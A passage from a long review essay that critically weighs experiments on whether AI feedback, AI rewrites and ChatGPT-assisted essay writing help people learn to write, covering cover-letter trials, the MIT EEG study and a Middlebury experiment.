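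The end-of-course test in Singh's trial was inconclusive about whether writing first helps. Out of 10 points, students who wrote first averaged 5.67, those who worked alone 5.70 and those with AI on demand 4.75. AI on demand came last, as direct AI did for Ates, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but with only 55 students in the comparison, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation. Many students had skipped the test because of a misprint in the syllabus.

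Their hints also show that judging first doesn't help much if you drop your own opinion as soon as the AI offers another. About 39% of the students who had written their own hint made it worse in some way after seeing GPT-4's. One had asked whether the programmer was using the right column of data, then rewrote the hint to name the correct column, which gave the answer away. Most students with access to GPT-4 also missed mistakes that it had missed, even an easy one about rounding.

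The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) covers students practising what to say to clients. They rated the exercise most valuable when they reflected on individual remarks and also got AI feedback. Reflection alone didn't raise their ratings. After seeing the feedback, they revised 15 of 17 responses, usually by combining their own wording with the AI's. The numbers are tiny, and, as in the studies of smooth practice, students' own ratings are weak evidence of learning.

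### Giving reasons for accepting a suggestion

Ates tested the memo only as part of a package. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a similar requirement separately in *Think Before You Accept*. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers made four of them deliberately bad. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. Sixty-five students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason each time.

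Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, against 65% for the others. They accepted good suggestions about as often (86% against 81%), so they weren't simply more suspicious of everything. Having students decide on suggestions one at a time was not enough to make them more selective. About 31% of those who decided without giving reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of another group that had a single button for accepting everything.

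Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding". Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory said its facts were wrong or doubtful. More often, students rejected it because it didn't suit their argument, and they could have rejected a sound theory for the same reason. Tao and colleagues suspect that writing reasons mostly helps students who already know the subject, because it makes them use what they know without adding to it. This doesn't fit easily with Ates's finding that students weak at using feedback gained most from the fuller procedures, but neither claim is well tested.

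Tao and colleagues did not check whether the revised proposals were better or test participants later. Half of the suggestions were deliberately bad, far more than a current chatbot would normally produce, so the acceptance rates don't describe ordinary use. The comparison does show that asking for a reason can change which suggestions people accept at the time, but not that it makes them better writers.

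A much larger study also found more engagement but did not show more learning. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, compared 13,037 students across three semesters as they wrote practice questions and notes for classmates. When the software prompted students to choose suggestions and discuss them with the AI, they edited an estimated 26% of their drafts afterwards, compared with 14% when they only received a list of comments. Classmates rated the resulting work 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.19.

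The semesters differed in other ways, though. The semester with plain comments used GPT-4o mini, while the one with choosing used the newer GPT-5 mini. The researchers also counted any later edit in the choosing group but only immediate edits in the plain group. In the remaining semester, students had an optional AI assistant and didn't use it for 99% of drafts, yet classmates rated their work 4.24, higher than the work that had received plain comments. Unless the comments did harm, that gap must come from other differences between the semesters, which could also explain part of the 0.14-point gain from choosing.

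### When the prompts stop

Reviewing other people's work is also practice in judgement, and an AI can take over some of it. Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, studied 1,625 students on ten courses who reviewed study materials made by their classmates. The AI, which was not a chatbot, used simple rules and measures of text similarity to spot reviews that were too vague or repeated the student's earlier comments, and then prompted the student to improve them.

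Every student got these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly split the students into four groups for another four weeks: one kept the prompts, one lost them, one got a self-monitoring checklist instead, and one got both. According to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, students who lost the prompts wrote shorter, less relevant reviews that repeated more of their earlier comments, though they didn't spend significantly less time writing. The AI flagged more of these reviews as needing work.

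Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students relied on the AI and did not learn from it. The experiment partly supports this, since four weeks of prompts did not teach students to review equally well without them. But every student started with prompts, so the experiment had no comparison group that never received them. The students who lost the prompts may have reviewed as well as such a group would have, or even a little better. The result is evidence that students did not form a habit, but it does not show that they lost a skill.

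The checklists are the closest thing here to self-assessment, and they did little. Darvishi and colleagues write that checklists could help fill the gap but were less effective than the AI, and PsyPost describes the checklist group's reviews as similarly poor to those of students with no help. Adding a checklist to the AI prompts brought no significant improvement either. A checklist is easy to tick through, whereas Ates's students had to judge their own draft and then saw that judgement next to another one.

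Students don't always rely on such help. In the later *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of the AI's suggestions led students to revise their reviews. They were more likely to revise when a suggestion was less accurate or less complete, possibly because it seemed to need correcting.

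## Cover letters rewritten by AI: learning from examples

The students who learned most in Ates's experiment had to judge their own drafts before they saw any AI comments. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that rewrites a draft should teach the least, because the writer only has to accept the new version. Many young Americans expect AI to have that sort of effect. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 Gallup survey of about 2,500 people aged 18 to 28, in which 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it makes them learn less. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* reports that in early 2026, eight in ten people surveyed aged 14 to 29 thought using AI was likely to make learning harder for them in future.

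Lira and a partly different team tested the belief and got the opposite result. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) describes three experiments in which people practised with an AI tool that rewrote cover letters for them, and afterwards wrote better letters without it.

### The lesson, the tool and the test

The researchers recruited 7,238 American adults, mostly with degrees, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter. Then they read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use only as much formatting as needed, and make it easy for the reader to respond.

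Participants then practiced on another bad letter. Some had a tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the same five principles. One of the bad letters opened with a 61-word sentence about the applicant's "enthusiastic interest" in a customer service job. The tool replaced that sentence with two short ones and a list of three labeled strengths.

Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the average was the main score.

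### Practising with the tool or alone

In the first experiment, with 2,238 people, one group practised with the tool, another practised alone and a third skipped the practice. On the unassisted test, the tool group averaged 5.01, against 4.53 for those who practised alone (d = 0.38) and 4.41 for those who didn't practise (d = 0.47). Most participants returned the next day for another unassisted test, and the tool group still led the solo group by about as much (d = 0.41).

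The lead had been much larger during practice (6.05 against 4.58), when the tool was doing much of the work. About a third of it remained once the tool was gone.

The tool group reached this result with less effort. Lira and colleagues report that its members typed about a quarter as many keystrokes as the solo group, although the group averages in the paper's supplement are much closer, at 383 and 431. Probably most people with the tool typed very little while a few typed a great deal. The tool group also rated its own effort lower (d = 0.31). Still, 95% changed something in the AI's text before submitting it.

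Before learning the results, 150 other people looked at screenshots of the experiment and predicted who would learn more. Nearly two-thirds ranked practising alone above practising with the tool. One wrote that AI "essentially just gives them the answer".

The tool helped more than solo practice, but solo practice added almost nothing to the lesson. The solo group did not do significantly better than people who skipped practice, either on the test (d = 0.09) or a day later (d = 0.05).

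The solo group also had a little AI help. After they submitted their practice letters, GPT-4o gave them one comment that praised something, named the principle the letter most needed and reworded a phrase as an illustration. The tool group got the same kind of comment as well as a full rewrite, and learned more. This challenges the view that AI should only critique, but the comment came after the letter was finished, so nobody had a chance to use it. AI feedback can teach a lot when people practise with it properly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

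### Professional editors and Google

In the second experiment, a harder test, 2,997 people each rewrote a letter alone, then came back later to improve it with one of three kinds of help. One group had the AI tool, another could browse Google results for cover letter examples, and the third received comments and an edited version of their letter from a professional editor. The editors had 25 years' experience on average, earned $100 for every 20 letters and were told to spend about seven minutes on each.

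On the unassisted test, the AI group scored higher than the Google group (d = 0.46) and slightly higher than the editor group (d = 0.20). Another 150 outsiders also guessed wrong, expecting the editors to help more than the AI. They would have paid 38 cents for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the AI's.

The AI group's advantage over the editor group is doubtful. Lira's team also showed pairs of test letters to people who didn't know how the writers had practised, and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Letters from the AI group and the editor group each won 51% of their pairings, while letters from the Google group won 47%. By this measure, people learned as much from AI rewrites as from editors.

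The tie is a little puzzling because the AI's rewrites were much better than the editors'. When the researchers ran the tool on the letters the editors had worked on, raters preferred the AI's version about twice as often. If better examples taught more, the AI group should have scored higher with human raters as well. Perhaps the editors' comments made up for their weaker examples, or perhaps an example only has to be good enough. In the other two experiments, the quality of the rewrite a person received had almost no relation to the quality of their own final letter (r = 0.06).

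Even if the AI only matched editors, that would be good news for beginners, who are unlikely to have an editor. The AI also produces its version within seconds.

### Reading the example without editing it

The third experiment, with 2,003 people, tested whether people could learn from seeing a good rewrite without working with the tool. One group only read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without being told that AI had written it. The others practised with the tool or alone.

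On the unassisted test, the readers beat the solo group (d = 0.37) by about as much as the tool group did (d = 0.34). During the exercise, they had typed nothing and spent about three minutes less than the solo group. On the test, they typed more and took longer than the solo group, possibly because the example had shown them how much there was to improve.

Editing the AI's text seems to have taught people nothing extra, and it did little to improve the letters. The AI's unedited version scored 7.83, while the letters people submitted after practising with the tool averaged 6.19.

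The evidence that this lasted overnight is less clear than the headline figures suggest. A day later, the readers still led the solo group by 0.32 and the tool group led it by 0.29, but those numbers pool three batches of participants. In the only preregistered batch, the tool group's lead was 0.07 and the readers' was 0.29, and neither was significant. That batch was too small to settle the question, with a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way. The next-day test in the first experiment was much larger and is firmer evidence.

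### What the marks reward

The lesson, the tool and the marking scheme all used the same five principles from *Writing for Busy Readers*, a book by Todd Rogers, one of the researchers, and Jessica Lasky-Fink. A person who copied the tool's style was therefore likely to score well, whether or not employers value that style.

In the first experiment, about 70% of the tool group's total gain over the solo group came from formatting and ease of navigation, which covers headings and the order of ideas. The tool group led by 1.1 points on formatting, 0.6 on navigation, and 0.2 or 0.3 on each of the other three principles. Someone who sees one of the tool's letters can quickly learn to break up a paragraph into a list with bold labels, but learning to write a short, plain sentence takes longer.

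To check GPT-4o's marking, Lira and a trained assistant marked 100 letters by the same principles. Their marks correlated at 0.74 with each other and at 0.70 with GPT-4o's, so the model applied the scheme about as consistently as a person would. To test whether GPT-4o favoured its own style, Lira and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Haiku mark the letters. Both checks used the same five principles, so the interview choices are a better guide to whether the letters had improved in a way that a reader would notice.

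| Practising with AI compared with | GPT-4o's marks (d) | Claude's marks (d) | Interview choices won (AI group v others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice (N = 2,238) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 54% v 47% |
| Practising alone (N = 2,238) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 54% v 50% |
| Practising alone (N = 2,003) | 0.34 | 0.41 | 51% v 47% |
| Google examples (N = 2,997) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 51% v 47% |
| Professional editors (N = 2,997) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 51% v 51% |

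The human raters' choices favoured the same groups as GPT-4o's marks, except for the editors, but the gaps were small. If raters had seen the same differences as GPT-4o, letters from the tool group in the first experiment would have won about 61% of their pairings, but they won 54%. Some of that shortfall is noise, because individual raters are inconsistent, but some of it probably reflects layout that earned marks under the marking scheme but that readers didn't value. The gain was real but modest, and the headline effect sizes overstate it.

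### How an example teaches

Lira and colleagues explain their results by arguing that how much people learn depends on both their effort and the quality of what they are learning from. AI may therefore reduce effort and still leave people better off, if it improves the material enough. Advice such as "use fewer words" is hard to act on, but people can see what it means by comparing a wordy letter with a concise version. Sadler similarly argues that people learn what a standard means from real pieces of work.

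The rival view is that effort is how people learn. Fan draws on research into "desirable difficulties", conditions such as recalling something unaided or finding one's own mistakes, which make practice harder but learning more durable. Fan argues that an assistant that takes over those parts by default removes chances to learn as well as tedium. As evidence from other tasks, The Learning Scientists' *Unwanted Ease* discusses an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people with AI help did better than a control group on the first twelve trials but worse on the last three. Fan adds that across Liu's experiments, which had 1,222 participants in all, the later harm (about −0.42) fell mainly on people who had asked the AI for solutions rather than hints.

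Both results can be right, because "effort" covers very different activities. Lira told Fortune magazine that some effort is part of the task and turns into learning, while much of the rest is friction that teaches nothing (Rogelberg, 2026, *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*). His advice was to "outsource the crap, not the craft".

Typing out a cover letter mostly adds work without teaching much, but comparing two versions and working out why one is better could teach something. The experiments measured keystrokes, minutes and how hard people felt they had worked, none of which shows how closely they studied the example. The results therefore refute the idea that more work always means more learning, but they don't show whether more thinking leads to more learning.

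Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to maths or programming, because a finished letter displays everything that makes it good, while the answer to a maths problem doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

In *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval*, Mejia-Domenzain, Frej and colleagues (2026) review research on learning from examples in what they call heuristic domains, where no fixed procedure leads to a correct answer. An example in such a domain has both a subject and a skill it demonstrates. A beginner studying a model chicken recipe needs to learn how to write clear instructions, but can easily focus on the dish instead. Teachers therefore add explanations to the example or ask learners to explain it themselves. In a 2007 study of argumentation by Schworm and Renkl, learners who had to explain the examples themselves learned most, although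 those given ready-made explanations felt they had learned most.

Mejia-Domenzain's team also ran an experiment, using software that searched a database of more than 180,000 recipes for one similar to the learner's but better, then highlighted what the learner's version lacked. With examples chosen for them, the 200 participants wrote better recipes, revised more and thought better of the software than with a standard example. The sample was much smaller than Lira's, and learners saw an existing text instead of a rewrite of their own, but the result fits Lira and colleagues' suggestion that the AI's examples work partly because they are personalised.

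Meyer, who ran the German trial of AI comments, hypothesizes that an AI essay could serve as a model if students study its argument, structure and vocabulary and then write a fresh draft in their own words. She told The Hechinger Report that this could work "as long as there's cognitive effort with it". Lira's participants did roughly what she describes, because they had to write a new letter right after seeing the example. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix an application and then sends it skips the step of writing a new one.

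### Using the tool for longer

No outside team appears to have repeated the cover letter experiments, though Lira's third experiment replicated the main result of the first. Each participant used AI only once, for a few minutes, and was tested no more than a day later, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who has the tool rewrite every letter for a year.

The nearest evidence comes from professional writing. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 133 US patent lawyers worked for three months, some of them with an AI writing assistant. The assistant improved their drafts, and junior lawyers gained most. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better on a later task without AI than those who had not,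 but junior lawyers who had used it did no better than other junior lawyers.

The juniors showed no detectable gain after three months of good examples, even though patent drafts, like cover letters, are formal documents with strict conventions. Perhaps a senior lawyer reading an AI draft already knows which parts deserve attention. Lira's participants were not experts, but they had just had a lesson telling them what to look for. There were few juniors, so a modest gain among them could have gone undetected.

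Students who learn to write professional messages without AI do something similar. In interviews for *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), they described writing a message, noticing that the tone or format was wrong, and then looking for a template or an old email that showed how to fix it. They already had a question in mind when they read the example. A chatbot that rewrites the message on request gives the student an answer before they have noticed a problem.

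In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the most thorough recent review of this literature, Deming (2026) concludes that AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for people who do their own thinking first, but that "it's bad to let AI think and write for you". Of the 75 studies of AI in education he reviewed, he counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Among the 14 he could confirm were preregistered, nine were positive, nearly the same proportion. The tally gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is a poor guide to how large the benefits are.

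Lira's experiments only partly contradict the second half of that advice. The researchers supplied the bad letters, so participants never had to decide which experience to mention or why they wanted the job, and the AI did none of that thinking for them. The evidence is less encouraging for essays that students drafted with ChatGPT, where the AI does supply the content.

### Stories and drawings

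A beginner could try the same method with fiction. The writer of the Denise passage could study the chatbot's rewrite, which opens with rain on the window and ends with the second cup going back. The useful point is that the second cup conveys grief without naming it, but the writer might just as easily conclude that good fiction uses clipped sentences or opens with weather. A rewritten cover letter is equally ambiguous in principle. Lira's participants avoided the problem because the lesson had already named the five things to notice, and those principles apply to nearly every business letter. Few rules in fiction are as dependable, and cutting the words for feelings, for example, would ruin a good deal of Jane Austen.

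Imitation is also a problem in stories, which are weaker when they resemble each other, though not in cover letters, which employers expect to look alike. AI suggestions seem to pull writers towards the same phrases. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), which is about using AI to help people write messages of gratitude, cites earlier work in which predictive text steered writers towards the wording it suggested. Beginners who learn from the same chatbot's rewrites may all improve but end up sounding alike. The cover letter experiments couldn't have detected this, because the marking scheme gave no credit for originality.

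Learning from a corrected example is also harder in drawing. A writer who reads a rewritten paragraph can see every word that changed and could type the same words. A beginner who receives a corrected portrait learns that the eyes should sit lower, but not how to place them next time or how to control the pencil. A drawing teacher who works over a student's sketch lets the student watch the order of the strokes, whereas a generated image usually shows only the result. So in this respect, drawing may be closer to maths than to letter-writing.

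For a story writer, the method most likely to work is Lira's whole procedure, not just the rewrite. The chatbot names one principle, such as using an object to convey a feeling, and applies it to the writer's own passage. The writer explains what changed and why it helps, as Schworm and Renkl's most successful learners did, and then writes a different scene alone, which is the easiest step to skip. Nobody seems to have tested this method on fiction.

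## Essays written with ChatGPT, and what writers kept afterwards

In the cover letter experiments, the AI supplied only the wording, but a student who writes an essay with ChatGPT can also get the argument and the facts from it. Two experiments tested what such students keep afterwards, and their results seem to conflict. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people who wrote with ChatGPT couldn't quote a sentence from an essay they had just finished. At Middlebury College, students with access to ChatGPT knew more about their topic a week later than students without it.

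### Brain activity during writing

In the MIT experiment, described in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recruited 54 adults, mostly students at five universities in the Boston area, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT as its only source, one could search the web with Google's AI answers turned off, and one had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants chose a prompt from the SAT, an American college entrance test, such as "Does true loyalty require unconditional support?" They had 20 minutes to write each essay while wearing a headset with 32 electrodes.

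The headset recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), a measure of the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. For each pair of electrodes, the researchers estimated how well the signal at one helped predict the signal at the other a moment later, which they call connectivity. They calculated it separately for slow and fast brain rhythms because neuroscientists associate different rhythms with different mental work. For example, theta waves, at four to eight cycles a second, tend to strengthen when people hold a lot in mind.

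The researchers then counted the pairs in which one group had a significantly stronger connection than the other. In the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles a second), the unaided writers had the stronger connection in 79 pairs and the ChatGPT users in 42. The unaided writers also led in theta, by 65 to 29, and in the slower delta band, by 78 to 31. In the faster beta band, the ChatGPT users led by 58 to 49, although the unaided writers' total connection strength was slightly higher.

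*The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, a blog post about the study, describes a Twitter thread with about 17 million impressions and rejects the claim that ChatGPT cuts brain connectivity by 47%. That number is probably the drop from 79 to 42, but those are counts of the pairs in which each group had the stronger connection, and they don't measure how strong the connections were. The total strength of the alpha connections that differed between the groups was about 19% lower in the ChatGPT group.

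The EEG measure can show that brain activity differed between groups during the task, but a difference was likely anyway. As the blog post points out, people writing alone type a lot, while people working with ChatGPT read, click and edit more, and an EEG can't easily separate those differences from differences in thinking.

Weaker connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean less thought. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list shifts in attention, changes of strategy and lower motivation as other explanations. When the ChatGPT group's connectivity fell in the third session, Kosmyna's team itself suggested that the brain had become more efficient at a familiar task.

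The number of comparisons is a further problem. With 1,024 electrode pairs in each band, about 50 would pass the usual threshold (p < 0.05) by chance even if the groups were identical. The researchers found between 94 and 121, so some of the difference is probably real. But neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so chance can push many pairs over the threshold together. Kosmyna's team says it corrected for multiple comparisons where they arose, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which p-values it had corrected.

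### Quoting your own essay

After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

| Gave a correct quotation | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The result for the first session is striking, but participants didn't know they would be asked to quote their essays. Once they expected the question, most of the ChatGPT users could quote theirs too. The gap in the third session, 12 against 16, could easily be chance in groups this small (p ≈ 0.23). The simplest explanation is that people don't memorise sentences they didn't write unless they have a reason to.

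The search engine group did about as well as the people with no tools. Stanković and colleagues argue that this fits poorly with the theory that people remember less the more they rely on outside help. People who searched the web still had to write their own sentences, which may explain the result.

Quoting is also a poor measure of learning. A writer can understand an argument without remembering the words, or the reverse. The researchers did ask participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but they didn't report how well anyone did.

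After the first essay, nine of the 18 ChatGPT users said it was entirely their own, compared with 16 of the unaided writers. Kosmyna's team interprets this as a weakened sense of control over one's thinking. Stanković and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the ChatGPT users were correctly reporting that they hadn't written all of it.

### The claim about cognitive debt

Kosmyna's team concludes that ChatGPT users can build up "cognitive debt", meaning that repeatedly relying on a chatbot replaces the effort of independent thinking, which saves work at first but later weakens critical thinking and creativity. The debt metaphor comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham introduced it in 1992 for teams that release immature code to save time and risk quality problems that nearly halt their work later.

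The claim that using ChatGPT builds up a debt depends heavily on a fourth session, in which the groups swapped, because the effects of a debt would have to show up later. Only 18 people took part. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and nine who had written alone now used it. All chose from topics they had already written about.

The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the unaided group had shown in its second and third sessions, which the researchers took as a sign of a lasting negative effect. But the unaided group had practised writing alone by then, and the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time in the study. The unaided group's first session is a fairer comparison, and the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than that. This comparison is also imperfect, because they were returning to a familiar topic.

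The evidence from quoting is worse, because the paper contradicts itself. In the results section, seven of the nine people who had just written alone gave a correct quotation, against one of the nine who had just used ChatGPT. The discussion section swaps these numbers, and the paper's argument that ChatGPT use impairs recall even after people stop rests on the swapped version. Stanković and colleagues noticed the contradiction but did not settle it. The results section is more plausible because it matches the first session, in which the people who had just used ChatGPT were the ones who couldn't quote. If it is right, the former ChatGPT users remembered their sentences once they wrote them themselves, and the main behavioural evidence for a lasting debt disappears.

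The researchers also found that the former ChatGPT users kept to a narrower set of ideas and reused phrases from their earlier essays. They call this finding preliminary, and it is less worrying because the topics were not new to these writers. Human teachers and an AI judge both gave their unaided essays high scores. This is the closest the study comes to testing unassisted writing, and it shows no sign of harm to their writing, though familiarity with the topics would have helped.

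These findings rest on very few people. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants. With nine people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. The participants were also unlikely to be novices. Most attended selective universities, whose students have already done well in exams, and nobody was teaching them to write.

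Kosmyna's team has since softened its language. The original paper referred to "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team instead urges researchers to explore "any potential changes in learning skills", and calls the conclusions preliminary because the paper had not been peer reviewed. According to TIME, the team released it early because review can take eight months or more and it wanted to draw attention to the issue. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna warns against overinterpreting the results and says the study can't answer questions about long-term effects. The team does not seem to have published a reply to Stanković and colleagues' specific points.

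The phrase "cognitive debt" has spread faster than the evidence for it, and its meaning has shifted. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a cycle in which delegating work to AI weakens students' ability to do it alone, so they delegate more. Storey, by contrast, uses the phrase for a programming team that no longer shares an understanding of its own software. Researchers could test whether the cycle occurs by following students for a year or two, but neither a survey nor four essay sessions can test it.

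### Better essays without more knowledge

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) raised a similar worry before the MIT study, in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*. They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, with a human expert on chat, with writing analysis tools or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the subject or how well they transferred that knowledge. They also reported similar motivation.

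Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which for a writer includes planning an essay and checking whether it works. Fan and colleagues found that the groups differed in how much they did these things and in what order. They suggested that ChatGPT may encourage "metacognitive laziness", a habit of avoiding such effort.

The "laziness" is an interpretation, and Fan and colleagues hedge it with "may" and "potentially". Later writers have been less careful. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a randomised study as indicating that frequent use of AI for essays can foster metacognitive laziness, but the study used a single writing task, which can't show what frequent use does.

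The finding about knowledge is also weaker than it sounds. With about 29 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The ChatGPT users may have learned somewhat more or somewhat less than the others. Still, the experiment is another example of essays improving without a detectable gain in the writers' knowledge.

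### Learning a new topic with ChatGPT

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes describe the Middlebury experiment in the July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They randomly assigned 211 undergraduates, nearly four times as many people as in the MIT study, to one of three unfamiliar topics: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. After a short test of what they already knew, the students had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an analytical essay of about 500 words.

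Half the students worked in a room where they could use AI, and each had a ChatGPT account open in a browser. The other half could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but not AI. Two supervisors watched each room. Everyone then took a five-question test with no AI or other resources. A week later, 204 of them returned for a ten-question test and a new essay on the same topic, again without help.

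On the first test, students with AI access averaged about 63%, against 56% for those without it (0.27 SD). A week later they were still about 5 percentage points ahead, which was again 0.27 SD because scores were less spread out. The range of plausible effects on the later test is wide, from roughly 0.03 to 0.50 SD. A third of the students with access never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, around 0.4 SD.

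AI access barely changed the quality of the essays students wrote on the first day. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the students who had been given access scored higher for style and clarity (0.30 SD) and relevance to the question (0.26 SD). The overall quality of their essays was 0.20 SD higher, which was not statistically significant.

The essay results are less reliable than the test results, which hardly changed between versions of the paper. In the March 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes reported that graders had rated the AI group's essays higher, but in the July version the gain on the first day was small and uncertain. Only two of the five essay dimensions had significant scores, and with five tested, one of those could be luck.

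How students used their time may explain part of the gain. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent about 48% of it writing, compared with 53% for those without, and about 48% reading and searching, compared with 44%. Students with AI also enjoyed the task more. Contractor and Reyes point out that a student at home might use the saved time for something else. Their experiment measured learning per minute in a room with little else to do, so it can't show whether AI access raises learning in an ordinary week.

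Some students also cheated on the tests, more often in the AI group (about 17% against 5%). The researchers estimate that this could account for up to a third of the gain on the first test.

### Who gained, and how they used it

Students in the bottom quarter by college grades gained almost nothing on the first test (0.05 SD), while those in the other three quarters gained between 0.19 and 0.29 SD. The pattern was similar when students were grouped by admission test scores. Each quarter contains only about 50 students, so these estimates are rough, but they contrast with the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, in which AI comments helped weaker writers most. Knowing what to ask ChatGPT about an unfamiliar subject may take more skill than following comments on an essay.

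The researchers had a language model sort the ChatGPT conversations. About half of the users collaborated with ChatGPT, mostly by asking it to explain things. About a third used it as a ghostwriter to do the work for them.

| Lead over students without AI (SD) | Essay, first day (with AI) | Essay, a week later (unaided) | Test, first day | Test, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with AI access | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
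| Had ChatGPT do the work | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Worked with ChatGPT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The ghostwriting group handed in much better essays on the first day, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students who worked with ChatGPT wrote no better essays at first but somewhat better ones later. People who worry about ghostwriting would expect these results.

However, the students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who had it write for them may have cared less about the topic from the start. They spent 8% less time on the task. The differences between the two kinds of user a week later could easily be due to chance, and the ghostwriting group did no worse than the students without AI on either the test or the essay. The table supports the claim that ghostwriting makes the immediate essay look better, but it gives only weak evidence of how much learning is lost.

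Students without AI access guessed that it would have raised their own test scores by 25 percentage points, about five times the real effect. Students with access guessed about 4 points, which was close to the real effect.

### Three different things to remember

The MIT and Middlebury results are compatible because MIT tested how well people remembered the exact words of their own essays, while Middlebury tested knowledge of a topic. A student might have ChatGPT draft a paragraph about why carbon capture is expensive, read it with interest, and remember the reason a week later without being able to quote a sentence from it.

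The tasks also differed in how ChatGPT could help. A student who has never heard of CRISPR has a lot to learn, and a chatbot can help by answering questions. An SAT prompt about loyalty calls for an opinion and some examples from life or books, so there is much less to explain, and the obvious way to use ChatGPT is to have it write. One MIT participant doubted that the prompt needed AI at all.

Neither experiment cleanly tested writing skill, which matters most to a beginner. The second Middlebury essay came closest, but it was on the same topic as the first. People write more clearly about things they understand, so the better marks for style could come from knowing more about blockchain rather than from improved writing skill. An essay on a new topic would have separated these explanations.

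The Middlebury result is of limited use to someone writing stories. A writer who sets a scene in a 1920s telephone exchange could learn from ChatGPT how the switchboard worked, and would probably remember it. The passage about Denise and the second cup needs no such research. It is hard because the writer has to choose and arrange what they already know, and ChatGPT's explanations of blockchain don't show that it can teach that.

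### Drafting alone before using ChatGPT

The advice to write first and bring in AI later also comes partly from the swapped session at MIT. When the nine writers who had worked unaided were given ChatGPT for the first time, their brain connectivity was higher than the ChatGPT group's had been in any earlier session. They also asked ChatGPT for information more often, and their essays mostly scored above average. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that schools should delay AI until learners have made enough effort of their own.

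This session is very weak evidence for the advice, though the advice may be right. The nine writers already knew their topic, and no group used ChatGPT on a familiar topic without first writing about it alone. The extra brain activity could therefore come from remembering the earlier essay. Nobody tested these writers without AI afterwards, so any effect on learning is a guess. If the results section is correct about quoting, only one of the nine could quote the new essay, so writing alone first did not appear to help them remember it.

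Tamara Tate, who studies the use of AI in teaching writing, makes a similar recommendation in *Brain drain?*. In her team's projects, students think first, then prompt the AI and keep revising and directing it until they are satisfied. Teachers and students told the team that they learned more this way than by taking the AI's first answer, though these are opinions rather than test results.

Ates's trial is much better evidence for making an effort first, but all of its students wrote their own drafts, so it can't show what happens when people use AI from the first sentence. The Middlebury students were allowed to do that, and on average they learned more than students without AI, so delaying AI use does not seem necessary when the aim is to learn about a topic. Whether a delay helps people learn to write is still unknown.

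## Stories and advertisements: AI as adviser or as writer

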